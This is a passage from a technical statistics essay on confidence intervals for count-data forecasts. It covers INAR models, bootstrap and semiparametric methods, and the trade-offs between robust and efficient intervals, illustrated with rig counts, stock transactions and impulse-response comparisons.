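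For a forecaster, that condition usually fails. Maximum likelihood measures the distance over all transitions, but the forecaster needs one probability after one particular count. The statistician Andreas Buja and coauthors point out that the slopes of a wrong regression model depend on the distribution of the explanatory variables. Similarly, the best-fitting INAR parameters depend on how often each count occurs. Two markets that behave identically after an idle day could still have different best-fitting probabilities for the day that follows, because they behave differently after busy days.

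When the model is wrong, the target also depends on the fitting method, as *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) points out for estimators in general. In the negative binomial example, least squares would recover the correct α of 0.5 and an average of one arrival. The Poisson model would then give a probability of e^(−1), or 0.37, that another zero follows a zero. The coverages above imply a limit near 0.33 for maximum likelihood. Both are "best-fitting" values, but the true probability is 0.44.

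Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian should base decisions on best-fitting values. They study a class of linear models in which the distribution of the data is known exactly, so only the model's error matters. The Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting value only under priors that treat this error as negligible, and small changes to those priors can make the result fail. A Bayesian with such priors must also keep assuming that the error is as small as possible, even after the data show that the model is badly wrong.

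Andrews and colleagues propose an interval that is centred on the best-fitting value and widens as the model fits worse. It has correct coverage on average over a class of priors, however wrong the model is. The mixed bootstrap interval lacks this coverage guarantee because it keeps shrinking as the record grows, even when the model fits badly.

### Bootstrapping the counting estimate

The fully non-parametric bootstrap targets the true probability. In simulations by Faymonville and colleagues, its coverage ranges across processes from 89.4% to 92.2% at n = 100 and from 93.8% to 95.8% at n = 5,000. The intervals are long, averaging about 0.5 at n = 100 and 0.07 at n = 5,000.

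Step 4 can produce limits below 0 or above 1. The percentile version avoids this by reporting the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the artificial estimates, which all lie between 0 and 1. For the counting estimate, the percentile version also has higher coverage in every case, by up to 2.8 percentage points.

The difference is larger for rare events. Faymonville and colleagues simulated Poisson INAR data and estimated the probability that the next count is 10, which occurs about four times in 100,000 observations. All three methods in the table use the correct model, so the results show how well the intervals perform when the probability is tiny but don't test them under a wrong model.

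| Coverage | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample formula | 85.4% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 94.6% |
| Bootstrap, steps 1 to 4 | 75.0% | 84.0% | 88.4% | 93.6% |
| Bootstrap, percentile version | 96.2% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |

Faymonville and colleagues attribute the improvement to the intervals staying between 0 and 1. That can't be the whole explanation. A negative lower limit never makes an interval miss a positive probability, so the misses must come from upper limits that are too low.

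Suppose the estimate is 4 in 100,000 and the percentile interval, which contains 95% of the artificial estimates, runs from 1 to 12 in 100,000. Step 4 reflects this interval around the estimate and gives −4 to 7, which misses a true value of 9. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns against the reflected interval because it extends further in the wrong direction when estimates are skewed.

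The percentile interval can also need a large sample to be accurate. For the mean of exponential data, Hesterberg finds that it needs about 2,400 observations for the error rate on each side to be within 10% of its nominal value. The reflected interval needs more than 8,000, and the bootstrap t needs only about 100. The bootstrap t takes more computation because it divides each difference by a standard error calculated from the same artificial series.

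Bootstrapping also doesn't solve the counting estimate's problem with events missing from the record. More than four in five series of 5,000 observations from this process contain no 10, and new series simulated from their counted transitions can't contain one either.

### Drilling rigs

Faymonville and colleagues applied the methods to the 417 weekly rig counts from Alaska, the last of which is zero. An earlier test of this series, in *Semi-parametric goodness-of-fit testing for INAR models* (Faymonville, Jentsch and Weiß, 2024), did not reject the INAR(1) structure. The variance of the counts is only 1.11 times their mean, so Poisson arrivals look reasonable. The model-based intervals use the fully parametric bootstrap.

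| Next week's count | Method | Estimate | Steps 1 to 4 | Percentile version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Poisson INAR | 0.882 | 0.840 to 0.963 | 0.849 to 0.914 |
| | Counting | 0.876 | 0.831 to 0.968 | 0.783 to 0.923 |
| Two or more | Poisson INAR | 0.007 | −0.007 to 0.012 | 0.004 to 0.012 |
| | Counting | 0.034 | −0.018 to 0.067 | 0.000 to 0.091 |

The two versions of an interval should be mirror images, and so have the same length. This is nearly true for counting, but the model's intervals from steps 1 to 4 are about twice as long as its percentile intervals, so the model's two versions can't come from the same artificial estimates.

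A rough calculation supports the shorter intervals. The fitted average is 0.125 starts a week. If Baker Hughes had recorded every start, the delta method would give an interval of length 0.060 for the probability of another zero. The record contains only total counts, so an interval based on it should be somewhat longer. The percentile interval has length 0.066, and the other has length 0.123.

The model and counting agree closely on the probability of another idle week. Faymonville and colleagues again describe the results as close for two or more rigs, but the counting estimate is almost five times the model's. The counted shares correspond to 89 earlier idle weeks, of which 78 were followed by a zero and three by a count of two or more. If the model's probability of 0.7% were right, the chance of three or more such jumps in 89 weeks would be only about 3%.

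Wilson's interval for three out of 89 runs from 1.2% to 9.4%, which is above the model's estimate of 0.7%. Rigs that sometimes start together could explain the difference. The evidence is thin, but a supplier stocking spare parts should be reluctant to rely on the model's estimate. The percentile interval for counting is also flawed, because it starts at zero even though the event has happened three times.

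### Stock-exchange transactions

The other data set, from the Deutsche Börse Group, gives the number of transactions in structured products on 404 trading days between February 2017 and August 2019. The test did not reject an INAR(1) structure here either, but the counts vary too much for Poisson arrivals. Faymonville and colleagues therefore also fitted a model with geometric arrivals. The geometric distribution gives k arrivals the probability π(1 − π)^k and makes zeros and large values more likely than a Poisson distribution with the same mean does.

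| Next day's count, after a zero | Method | Estimate | Parametric bootstrap | Series from counted transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Poisson INAR | 0.320 | 0.272 to 0.368 | 0.260 to 0.382 |
| | Geometric INAR | 0.493 | 0.447 to 0.529 | 0.455 to 0.525 |
| | Counting | 0.488 | – | 0.402 to 0.575 |
| Two | Poisson INAR | 0.208 | 0.184 to 0.234 | 0.182 to 0.237 |
| | Geometric INAR | 0.127 | 0.119 to 0.137 | 0.119 to 0.137 |
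| | Counting | 0.132 | – | 0.068 to 0.182 |

The counted shares correspond to 129 earlier days without a transaction, 63 of which were followed by another such day. The Poisson model predicts only 41, about four standard errors too few. A Poisson distribution with 49% zeros would have a mean of 0.72, but the average number of arrivals is above one in both fitted models. The Poisson model cannot match both the share of zeros and the mean, so the maximum likelihood fit is a compromise that is badly wrong after an idle day.

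For the Poisson model, the mixed interval for the probability of another zero is 28% longer than the parametric one, and King and Roberts treat this kind of discrepancy as a sign of a wrong model. But the longer interval still ends at 0.382, far below the counted share, so a forecaster who relied on it to allow for model error would still be misled.

The geometric model agrees with counting on both events, and its parametric interval for another zero is about half as long as the counting interval. This is good evidence for using the model after an idle day, although Faymonville and colleagues chose it after seeing the same data. Its very short interval for a count of two is less trustworthy, because the model's probability of a two after a zero is π(1 − π)², which cannot exceed 0.148. The geometric family therefore excludes much of the counting interval, whatever the data.

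The geometric distribution also does not seem to fit the arrivals exactly. Without assuming a distribution, Faymonville and Jentsch estimated the ratio of the arrivals' variance to their mean at 1.62, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 1.85. The interval excludes both the Poisson ratio of 1 and the fitted geometric distribution's ratio of 2.03, so the geometric model may still be wrong about very busy days.

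Comparing the counting and Poisson estimates revealed the Poisson model's error because it was large, about 0.17. The comparison would usually not have revealed an error of 0.05, which is roughly one standard error of the counting estimate. But an error of that size is two standard errors of the Poisson estimate, enough to reduce the coverage of the model's 95% interval to below 50%.

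## Relaxing only the doubtful part of the model

In the stock-exchange example, a test did not reject the INAR(1) structure, but the Poisson distribution fitted the arrivals badly. A forecaster in this position can keep the rule that each unit survives independently with probability α and let the data determine the distribution of arrivals. This semiparametric model allows for drilling rigs that start in pairs, but it still assumes that rigs stop independently of one another.

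### Fitting the model with free arrivals

Let g(k) be the probability of k arrivals. For observed counts x₁ to x_T, the likelihood is

L(α, g) = Πₜ Σⱼ C(xₜ₋₁, j) α^j (1 − α)^(xₜ₋₁−j) g(xₜ − j),

where t runs from 2 to T, and j, the number of survivors, runs from 0 to the smaller of xₜ and xₜ₋₁. In a Poisson model, λ would fix every g(k). Here each g(k) is a separate parameter, and the only restrictions are that none is negative and that they sum to one. A step from 0 to 2 contributes g(2), because both units must be new. A step from 2 to 1 contributes 2α(1 − α)g(0) + (1 − α)²g(1), because the remaining unit may be old or new.

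Drost, van den Akker and Werker (2009), in *Efficient estimation of autoregression parameters and innovation distributions*, proposed maximizing this likelihood over α and g together. The fitted g gives zero probability to any number of arrivals above the largest count in the record, so the search involves only a finite number of parameters.

The forecast distribution then follows from the fitted values:

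P(X_{T+1} = i | x_T) = Σⱼ C(x_T, j) α̂^j (1 − α̂)^(x_T−j) ĝ(i − j).

Suppose α̂ is 0.5 and the fitted probabilities of zero, one and two arrivals are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.15. After a count of 2, the next count is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 0.30, and 2 with probability 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.15. The probability of a 1 or 2 is therefore about 0.59, compared with 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 after a count of 0.

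The main advantage over counting is that every step in the record helps to estimate α and g, so the forecaster can compute a probability even after a count that has never occurred.

### The best forecast within the INAR class

McCabe, Martin and Harris (2010), in *Efficient Probabilistic Forecasts for Counts*, proved that this forecast distribution is asymptotically efficient within the INAR class. Drost and colleagues had already shown that the estimates of α and g are efficient in the sense of Hájek's convolution theorem. McCabe and colleagues showed that the forecast distribution is a smooth enough function of α and g for a linear approximation to work even with infinitely many arrival probabilities, so the forecast is efficient too.

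For one lag, the proof requires the probability of no arrivals to be strictly between 0 and 1, and the number of arrivals to have a finite fifth moment. For forecasts several steps ahead, the probabilities of very large numbers of arrivals must also fall quickly enough, as they do for the Poisson and negative binomial distributions.

Efficiency here is relative to a class in which the arrivals can have almost any distribution. A Poisson fit can still be more precise if the arrivals are Poisson. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the Poisson fit is not regular in the larger class. It becomes biased if the arrivals depart even slightly from a Poisson distribution.

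### How much data the free estimate needs

McCabe and colleagues compared the free estimate with a Poisson fit on simulated INAR(1) series with α = 0.6. The arrivals were Poisson with mean 2, binomial with a variance of 0.6 times the mean, or negative binomial with a variance of 1.4 times the mean. For each setting they ran 10,000 replications and averaged the squared error of the one-step probabilities separately over all counts, the upper 10% tail of the true forecast distribution and its lower 25% tail. The table gives the free estimate's mean squared error divided by the Poisson fit's, so values below 1 mean the free estimate was more accurate.

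| Arrivals | Part of the distribution | T = 100 | T = 500 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | All counts | 4.95 | 4.43 | 5.61 |
| | Upper 10% | 5.23 | 4.34 | 10.27 |
| | Lower 25% | 4.05 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| Binomial | All counts | 1.19 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| | Upper 10% | 1.40 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| | Lower 25% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Negative binomial | All counts | 3.33 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| | Upper 10% | 4.08 | 1.39 | 0.74 |
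| | Lower 25% | 2.63 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

When the Poisson assumption is right, ignoring it increases the estimation error about as much as discarding three quarters of the data. The value of 10.27 looks like an anomaly, because the free estimate's error in that tail rose slightly between 500 and 1,000 observations when it should have halved. The maximization may have failed in some replications.

With negative binomial arrivals, the wrong Poisson fit is still much more accurate at T = 100. Its bias stays fixed as T grows while the variances of both methods shrink, so the inverse of the ratio should rise linearly with T, and it nearly does. By linear interpolation, the two methods are equally accurate at about 440 observations over all counts, 260 in the lower tail and 720 in the upper tail. With binomial arrivals, whose forecast distributions differ more in shape from those of the Poisson model,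 the two methods are equally accurate over all counts at only about 130 observations.

The free estimate has very little bias in either tail. With negative binomial arrivals and 500 observations, its average bias in the lower tail is less than 0.01 percentage points per count, while the Poisson fit is too low by about 0.7 points. The Poisson fit underestimates both tails with negative binomial arrivals and overestimates both with binomial arrivals. McCabe and colleagues report that the Poisson fit's bias can be up to 670 times as large as the free estimate's, but such ratios mean little when the smaller bias is almost zero. With 100 observations, the free estimate's problem is its high variance. Penalizing large jumps between neighbouring arrival probabilities reduces this variance and improves the estimates in small samples, as Faymonville, Jentsch and colleagues (2022) show in *Semiparametric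 estimation of INAR models using roughness penalization*.

McCabe and colleagues also applied the method to 480 counts of "iceberg" sell orders for Deutsche Telekom shares, taken every ten minutes over ten trading days in 2004. Iceberg orders show other traders only part of their volume. The estimated probability of no iceberg order in the next interval was 32%, whereas 48% of intervals in the whole record had none. The queue interpretation fits these data well during the day, but the exchange deletes all iceberg orders each evening. No orders can therefore survive the nine overnight steps among the 479, but the likelihood uses the same model for those steps as for the rest.

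### Confidence intervals with free arrivals

The limiting distribution in the theorem is awkward to calculate. Jentsch and Weiß (2017) proposed a bootstrap that generates artificial series by thinning with α̂ and drawing arrivals from ĝ. They proved that it works for statistics built from averages of the observed counts, but the estimated arrival distribution is not one of these statistics. Faymonville and Jentsch extended the proof to α̂ and ĝ jointly, and therefore to smooth functions of them, such as a forecast probability.

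For their proof, Faymonville and Jentsch require every g(k) to be positive and to fall no faster than exponentially, a condition that Drost and colleagues did not state. If some number of arrivals has a true probability of zero, its estimate cannot fall below zero, so the error cannot be approximately normal. The binomial arrivals in the simulation above violate the condition because they never exceed four. Poisson arrivals also violate it, because the k! in the denominator makes their probabilities fall faster than any exponential, although Faymonville and Jentsch list them as an example that satisfies it. The theorem as stated covers geometric and negative binomial arrivals, but the evidence for the Poisson case comes from simulation.

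They simulated the same three processes as in the earlier comparison of plug-in and counting intervals. They do not name the event, but it is presumably again a next count of 1 or 2. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals from the free INAR fit, with mean length in brackets.

| Data | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson INAR | 91.8% (0.210) | 93.8% (0.089) | 94.4% (0.066) | 94.6% (0.028) |
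| Negative binomial INAR | 91.6% (0.216) | 94.8% (0.090) | 94.6% (0.064) | 94.4% (0.029) |
| INARCH | 91.6% (0.215) | 75.2% (0.094) | 55.8% (0.065) | 37.2% (0.029) |

For Poisson INAR data at n = 5,000, the free interval is about 1.5 times as long as the interval from the correct Poisson model (0.019) and less than half as long as the counting interval (0.065). When the arrivals are negative binomial, the free interval keeps its coverage, unlike the Poisson model's interval.

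Freeing the arrival distribution also protects the estimate of α. On the negative binomial series, the Poisson model has the right survival rule but the wrong arrival distribution, and maximum likelihood adjusts α to compensate. As a result, the Poisson model's intervals for α cover the true value in only 49.0% of samples at n = 1,000, compared with 94.8% for the free fit.

Rare arrival counts remain a problem. If weekly arrivals are Poisson with mean 1, the probability of four in a week is 1.5%. The free intervals cover this probability only 44.6% of the time at n = 100 and 85.2% at n = 1,000, because a short record may contain no such week.

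The gain over counting can also be small. In the stock-exchange data, the free estimate of the probability that a day without a transaction is followed by another is 0.459, with an interval from 0.386 to 0.539. The counting interval is only about 13% longer. Days after a zero show the number of arrivals directly, and this record has many of them, so the other days add little information. The free model should help more after an unusually busy day, because few days in the record match it.

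### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian forecaster can also leave the form of the arrival distribution unspecified, but needs a prior over all possible arrival distributions. Bisaglia and Canale, in *Bayesian nonparametric forecasting for INAR models* (2016), use a mixture of normal distributions rounded to whole numbers, with a Dirichlet process as the prior for the mixture. This prior allows any number of components but favours a few large ones. A mixture of Poisson distributions would be simpler, but it cannot represent arrivals whose variance is smaller than their mean.

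Their algorithm repeatedly simulates how each count divides into survivors and arrivals, then updates α and the arrival distribution given that division. Each round produces one possible forecast distribution, so the spread of an event's probability across rounds gives a credible interval for that probability. Bisaglia and Canale applied the method to 150 days of visits to a website to estimate the probability of at most two visits on each of the following six days.

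They tested the forecasts on 500 simulated series per setting with the quadratic score, 2p(y) − Σⱼ p(j)² − 1, where p is the forecast distribution and y is the outcome. (Their printed formula squares p(y), which could not have produced the reported scores.) They conclude that the method also suits fairly short series, because the scores barely changed between 50 and 250 observations.

The stability may have a less favourable explanation. With α = 0.5 and Poisson arrivals with mean 4, the average one-step score at n = 250 was −0.906. A forecaster who knew the process exactly would average about −0.88, and one who ignored the latest count and always gave the long-run distribution would average about −0.90. The standard error of the reported average is about 0.004, so the method seems to have gained almost nothing from the latest count in this setting. The estimates of the arrival distribution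 did improve with more data, and their average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution fell from 1.43 at n = 50 to 0.47 at n = 250.

### When the survival rule is wrong

In the INARCH row of the table of intervals, free arrivals do not stop coverage from falling as n grows. At n = 5,000 it is 37.2%, compared with 8.4% for the Poisson INAR model and 96.8% for the counting interval.

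The reason is that INAR arrivals have the same distribution whatever the last count was. In the simulated INARCH process, the variance of the next count after a count of x is 1 + 0.5x. An INAR model with α = 0.5 has a variance of v + 0.25x, where v is the variance of the arrivals, so no arrival distribution can give the right variance after every count. If the forecaster chooses v = 1.5 to match the average variance, the model's variance is 1.5 after a zero, when it should be 1, and 2.5 after a 4, when it should be 3.

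McCabe and colleagues recommend starting with the efficient INAR forecast, even when the data may come from outside the INAR class, and then comparing it with other models on later outcomes. This is a reasonable starting point, but neither the efficiency theorem nor the bootstrap theorem covers data from outside the class.

### Testing the INAR structure

Faymonville, Jentsch and Weiß developed a test of the whole INAR class. The test makes no assumption about the arrival distribution. It uses the joint probability generating function of two consecutive counts, E(u^Xₜ v^Xₜ₋₁) for u and v between 0 and 1, which determines their joint distribution.

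In an INAR(1) model, each existing unit contributes a factor of u if it survives and 1 if it does not, which averages 1 + α(u − 1). The arrivals contribute E(u^εₜ). The function is therefore

E(u^εₜ) · E[(v(1 + α(u − 1)))^Xₜ₋₁].

The forecaster estimates it once from this formula, using the free fit, and once by averaging u^xₜ v^xₜ₋₁ over the record. The test statistic is n times the integral of the squared difference between the two estimates, with a weight that can emphasize values of u and v near 1. Critical values come from the bootstrap of Jentsch and Weiß.

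When the data come from an INAR model, the test at the 5% level rejects in 2 to 5% of samples in most settings. It also avoids rejecting the structure when only the arrival distribution is wrong. On the negative binomial series with 500 observations, it rejects in about 5% of samples, while an earlier test of the Poisson INAR model rejects in 90%.

Its power against INARCH data varies widely. The table gives rejection rates with the weighting that Faymonville, Jentsch and Weiß recommend.

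| INARCH process | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, α = 0.3 | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| β = 1, α = 0.5 | 15.9% | 65.8% |
| β = 1, α = 0.75 | 60.4% | 99.9% |
| β = 3, α = 0.3 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| β = 3, α = 0.5 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| β = 3, α = 0.75 | 18.5% | 63.4% |

The simulation of intervals uses the process with β = 1 and α = 0.5. At n = 100 the test misses it in 84% of samples, but this does little harm because the free interval still has 91.6% coverage. At n = 500 the test still misses it in a third of samples, and coverage has fallen to 75.2%.

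Faymonville, Jentsch and Weiß attribute some of the low rejection rates to the flexibility of the INAR class, which can closely approximate certain INARCH processes. But with β = 3 and α = 0.5, an INAR model that matches the mean and the average variance understates the variance by about 10% after a count one standard deviation above average. The test almost never detects this discrepancy with 500 observations.

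The test can also miss dependence on earlier counts. For 460 one-minute counts of transactions in Ericsson shares, the version based on two consecutive counts did not reject an INAR(1) model, but a version based on three did. In simulations with a second-lag coefficient of 0.3, adding the third count raised the rejection rate at n = 500 from 52.5% to 95.8%. A forecaster relying on the INAR structure should run both versions and treat a failure to reject in a short record as only weak evidence for the model.

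## Limits on confidence intervals that are both short and robust

Every interval discussed so far that was shorter than the counting interval relied on an assumption and lost coverage when that assumption failed. Several theorems show that the ideal procedure, which would use the model only when it is right, is largely impossible, because a model error can be too small to detect and still bias the estimate by more than its standard error.

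### Errors that shrink as the record grows

If the model error stays fixed as the record grows, coverage falls towards zero and a good test detects the error almost surely. Neither result applies to a forecaster who has 100 observations and cannot tell whether the model is wrong by about one standard error.

Theorists often study local misspecification, in which the model's error shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n grows. The bias and the standard error then shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same however long the record is. The bias would become negligible relative to the standard error if the model's error shrank faster, and would dominate it if the error shrank more slowly. At the 1/√n rate, no test detects the error with probability approaching one.

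Assuming that the model's error shrinks as the sample grows is a way to approximate a single record in which bias and sampling error are of similar size. It is not a claim that real models become more accurate as data arrive. Hjort used the same assumption to derive limits on how wrong a simple model can be before a larger one is more accurate, such as 0.779/√n for the exponential model.

### Two estimates of the effect of a shock

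*Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods macroeconomists use to estimate impulse responses under local misspecification. An impulse response is the effect of an unexpected change today, such as a surprise rise in interest rates, on the expected value of a series h periods later.

A vector autoregression predicts each of several series from recent values of all of them. The economist fits these one-step equations and applies them h times, so the response at long horizons is extrapolated from short-run behaviour. For each horizon h, a local projection uses a separate regression of the value h periods later directly on today's value, with earlier values as controls. The autoregression corresponds to the plug-in estimate, and the local projection to the counting estimate.

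*Local Projections or Vector Autoregressions* (2026), a primer by the same economists, illustrates the difference with a single series:

Xₜ = 0.85Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ + 0.1εₜ₋₁,

where εₜ is an unpredictable shock. A shock of one unit raises the series by 0.95 after one period and by 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81, after two. An autoregression with one lag ignores the last term and estimates the two-period response by squaring its fitted coefficient. In long records its answer is too low by about 0.04, while a local projection that controls for one earlier value is off by less than 0.001. But with 240 observations, the local projection has a standard error of about 0.085, compared with 0.058 for the autoregression.

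The local projection's bias is so small because it is a product of two small numbers. Leaving older values out of a regression causes bias only if they affect the outcome and also correlate with the part of today's value that the controls do not explain. If the model error is of order 1/√n, that effect and that correlation are too, so the local projection's bias is of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the autoregression. Montiel Olea and colleagues call this property double robustness. The local projection's interval therefore keeps its coverage even for some errors large enough for a test to detect almost surely.

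### The worst bias for an error of a given size

To find the largest possible bias, allow the series to depend on any number of past shocks:

Xₜ = ρXₜ₋₁ + εₜ + (a₁εₜ₋₁ + a₂εₜ₋₂ + …)/√n, with a₁² + a₂² + … ≤ M².

M measures the size of the error, and M²/n is roughly the share of the autoregression's residual variance that comes from past shocks. For M = 1 and 100 observations, this share is 1%.

In large samples, the bias of the autoregression's estimate, multiplied by √n, is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where

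wₗ = hρ^(h−1)(1 − ρ²)ρ^(ℓ−1) − ρ^(h−ℓ),

and the last term applies only when ℓ is at most h. The part before the minus sign comes from the error in the fitted coefficient, and the last term is the effect of past shocks that the autoregression leaves out of the response. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most M times the square root of w₁² + w₂² + …, and it reaches this limit when the a's are proportional to the w's.

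Let V_A and V_L be the variances of the autoregression and the local projection, multiplied by n. The sum of the squared w's turns out to equal V_L − V_A. In the example, V_L is 1.72 and V_A is 0.80, and the squared w's add up to 0.92. Dividing the largest bias by the autoregression's standard error gives

worst-case bias in standard errors = M√(V_L/V_A − 1).

The result has a more general explanation. Since the local projection has no bias of this order, the autoregression's bias is the average gap between the two estimates. If the model is right, Hájek's convolution theorem implies that the local projection's error is the autoregression's error plus independent noise, so the variance of the gap is V_L − V_A. A model error of size M can shift the average gap by at most M times the gap's standard deviation.

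Suppose the autoregression's standard error is half the local projection's, so V_L/V_A is 4. With M = 1, the bias can reach √3, or about 1.73, times the autoregression's standard error. At that bias, by the earlier coverage formula, the autoregression's nominal 90% interval contains the true response only about 47% of the time.

Testing the model gives little protection. The Hausman test rejects the model if the gap between the two estimates is too large relative to its standard deviation. In the worst case the gap is M standard deviations on average, so for M = 1 a test at the 10% level detects the error only about 26% of the time. Even the best possible 10% test, which requires knowing the exact form of the error, would detect it only 39% of the time if the shocks are normal.

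| Size of the error, M | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case coverage of the autoregression's 90% interval | 90% | 78% | 47% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Chance that a 10% Hausman test detects the error | 10% | 14% | 26% | 64% | 91% |

The formula also implies that the more precise the autoregression is relative to the local projection, the larger its possible bias. If it is no more precise, small errors of this kind cannot bias it. The primer gives an example with M = 1, 100 observations and an autoregression whose standard error is 0.4 times the local projection's, which is roughly the median ratio at horizons beyond a year in the studies it re-examines. In this example, the bias can reach 2.3 standard errors.

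Adding lags to the autoregression can remove the bias, but only by raising the variance to that of the local projection. The version published in *Econometrica* in July 2026 states that the autoregression's interval is robust if and only if the autoregression has so many lags that its interval is as wide as the local projection's. *Supplement to "Doubly Robust Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic"* (2026) extends the bound to several responses at once. The worst case then depends on the combination of responses for which the autoregression gains the most precision, so a joint confidence region can have even lower coverage than the separate intervals.

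### Widening the interval to allow for bias

A forecaster willing to assume a maximum M can build a bias-aware interval, which is wide enough to keep its coverage under the worst bias. When the autoregression has half the local projection's standard error and M = 1, a 90% bias-aware interval must extend 3.01 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.645, which makes it only 8% shorter than the local projection's interval. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that the bias-aware interval is shorter than the local projection's only if M is small. With the standard errors in this example, it is longer for any M above about 1.16.

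Averaging the two estimates works better. Give the local projection weight w and the autoregression weight 1 − w. The worst-case mean squared error, multiplied by n, is

V_A + (V_L − V_A)(w² + (1 − w)²M²),

which is smallest when w = M²/(1 + M²). This is the minimax weight, meaning that it minimizes the largest possible error. It depends only on M and not on the two variances. For M = 1 the estimates get equal weight, and in the example the worst-case root mean squared error is 21% lower than that of either estimate alone. For M = 3, the local projection gets 90% of the weight.

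The average is still biased, so its usual 90% interval covers the true response only 83% of the time in the worst case with M = 1. The next table gives the lengths of bias-aware 90% intervals as a fraction of the length of the local projection's interval, again when the autoregression's standard error is half the local projection's.

| Size of the error, M | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
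| Around the autoregression's estimate | 0.66 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 1.97 |
| Around the minimax average | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The average gives a somewhat shorter interval even when M is 2 or 3. But both intervals require the forecaster to choose a limit in advance, and the data help little with that choice because they barely distinguish M = 0 from M = 1. If the forecaster assumes M = 1 and the actual error has M = 2, the bias-aware interval around the autoregression's estimate covers the true response only 33% of the time in the worst case.

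### What carries over to forecast probabilities

The results for local projections do not apply directly to forecast probabilities, because an impulse response is the difference between a forecast with the shock and one without it, while a forecast probability is the level of a single forecast. The general argument behind the bias bound still applies when the model error is small, one estimate is efficient under the model, and another stays unbiased when the model is wrong. The plug-in and counting estimates meet these conditions if the forecaster matches past occasions correctly. The worst-case bias of the plug-in estimate, in standard errors, is therefore M√(V_c/V_m − 1), where V_c and V_m are the variances of the counting and plug-in estimates, and M²/n is now the average squared relative error in the model's probabilities.

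The earlier comparison for normal data shows how much this depends on the event. With 1,000 independent draws, an error with M = 1 typically changes the model's probabilities by about 3%, but the worst error for a rare event is concentrated in the tail.

| Probability of the event under the normal model | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability under the worst error | 51% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
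| Bias of the plug-in estimate, in standard errors | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Coverage of the plug-in 95% interval | 88% | 84% | 62% | 3% |

The last column is only a rough approximation because so few draws fall that far out. Coverage is low because the normal model gives a short interval around 0.1%, even though a sample of 1,000 draws is too small to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. Such a sample contains on average one draw that far out in the first case and two in the second.

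Relying on the model carries little risk when it reduces variance only slightly. If weekly rig starts have a Poisson average of 1/8, counting the weeks without a start estimates the probability of such a week with a variance only 6.5% larger than that of the plug-in estimate. With M = 1, the plug-in estimate's bias is at most a quarter of a standard error, and its 95% interval still has about 94% coverage.

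A cleverer interval could not be much shorter either. John Pratt showed in 1961 that an interval's average length is the probability that it contains a given value, summed over all candidate values. Suppose the model is right and the event has probability p. A robust interval must also contain the value p + τ at least 95% of the time under any process in which p + τ is the true probability. If τ is small, the closest such process is hard to tell from the model. The interval must therefore contain p + τ with probability at least Φ(1.645 − |τ|/s_c) even when the model is right, where s_c is the standard error of the counting estimate.

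Adding this up over all values of τ gives an average length of at least 3.33s_c, compared with 3.92s_c for the counting interval. So in large samples, an interval that keeps 95% coverage under all small errors can be at most about 15% shorter than the counting interval, even when the model is exactly right. The interval from the correct model was about 70% shorter in the earlier simulations, so a forecaster who insists on robustness has to give up most of that gain.

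The counting estimate does not share the double robustness of local projections. If the next count depends slightly on older counts, matching on the latest count alone omits that effect from the forecast entirely, and no second small factor shrinks the resulting bias. An omitted dependence of order 1/√n therefore biases the counting estimate by order 1/√n, which is comparable to its standard error. Counting is robust to a wrong distribution for the next count, but less robust to an omitted lag than a local projection is.

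### When past occasions do not repeat exactly

For rig counts, the plug-in and counting intervals both shrink like 1/√n, so the robust interval is wider only by a constant factor. That factor grows with the length of the record if the forecaster conditions on a continuous measurement such as humidity. Barber's earlier results assumed nothing about how the probability of rain changes with humidity. Here we assume that it changes smoothly, with a slope of at most L.

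*Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) gives the shortest average length that an interval for such a curve at one point can guarantee. The order of this length is

L^(1/(1+2β)) n^(−β/(1+2β)),

where β measures smoothness. A limit on the slope corresponds to β = 1. A limit on how fast the slope changes corresponds to β = 2, and L is then that limit. With a thousand times as much data, the interval becomes 10 times shorter if β = 1 and 16 times shorter if β = 2. The interval from a correct parametric model becomes 32 times shorter.

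Low (1997) proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that no interval can be valid for every curve with β = 1 and also shorten at the faster rate when the true curve is smoother. His result concerns the estimation of a probability density. If an interval keeps its coverage for every density in a class defined by the densities' derivatives, its average length cannot shrink at a faster rate than that of the best fixed-length interval for the whole class.

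In the humidity example, suppose there are 1,000 past days with humidity spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true probability of rain is 0.25 at every humidity. A second possible curve is the same except for a small triangular bump that peaks at 0.33 at today's humidity. If the bump's sides have the maximum allowed slope of 1, it covers about 160 days and adds about six rainy days to the 40 expected there. The number of rainy days on those days has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the two curves are hard to tell apart from the record. An interval that is valid for both curves must often contain both 0.25 and 0.33, even if there is no bump.

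With a million days, a bump a tenth as high is equally hard to detect. A forecaster who knew the probability was constant could estimate it with a standard error of 0.0004, about a twentieth of the height of that bump.

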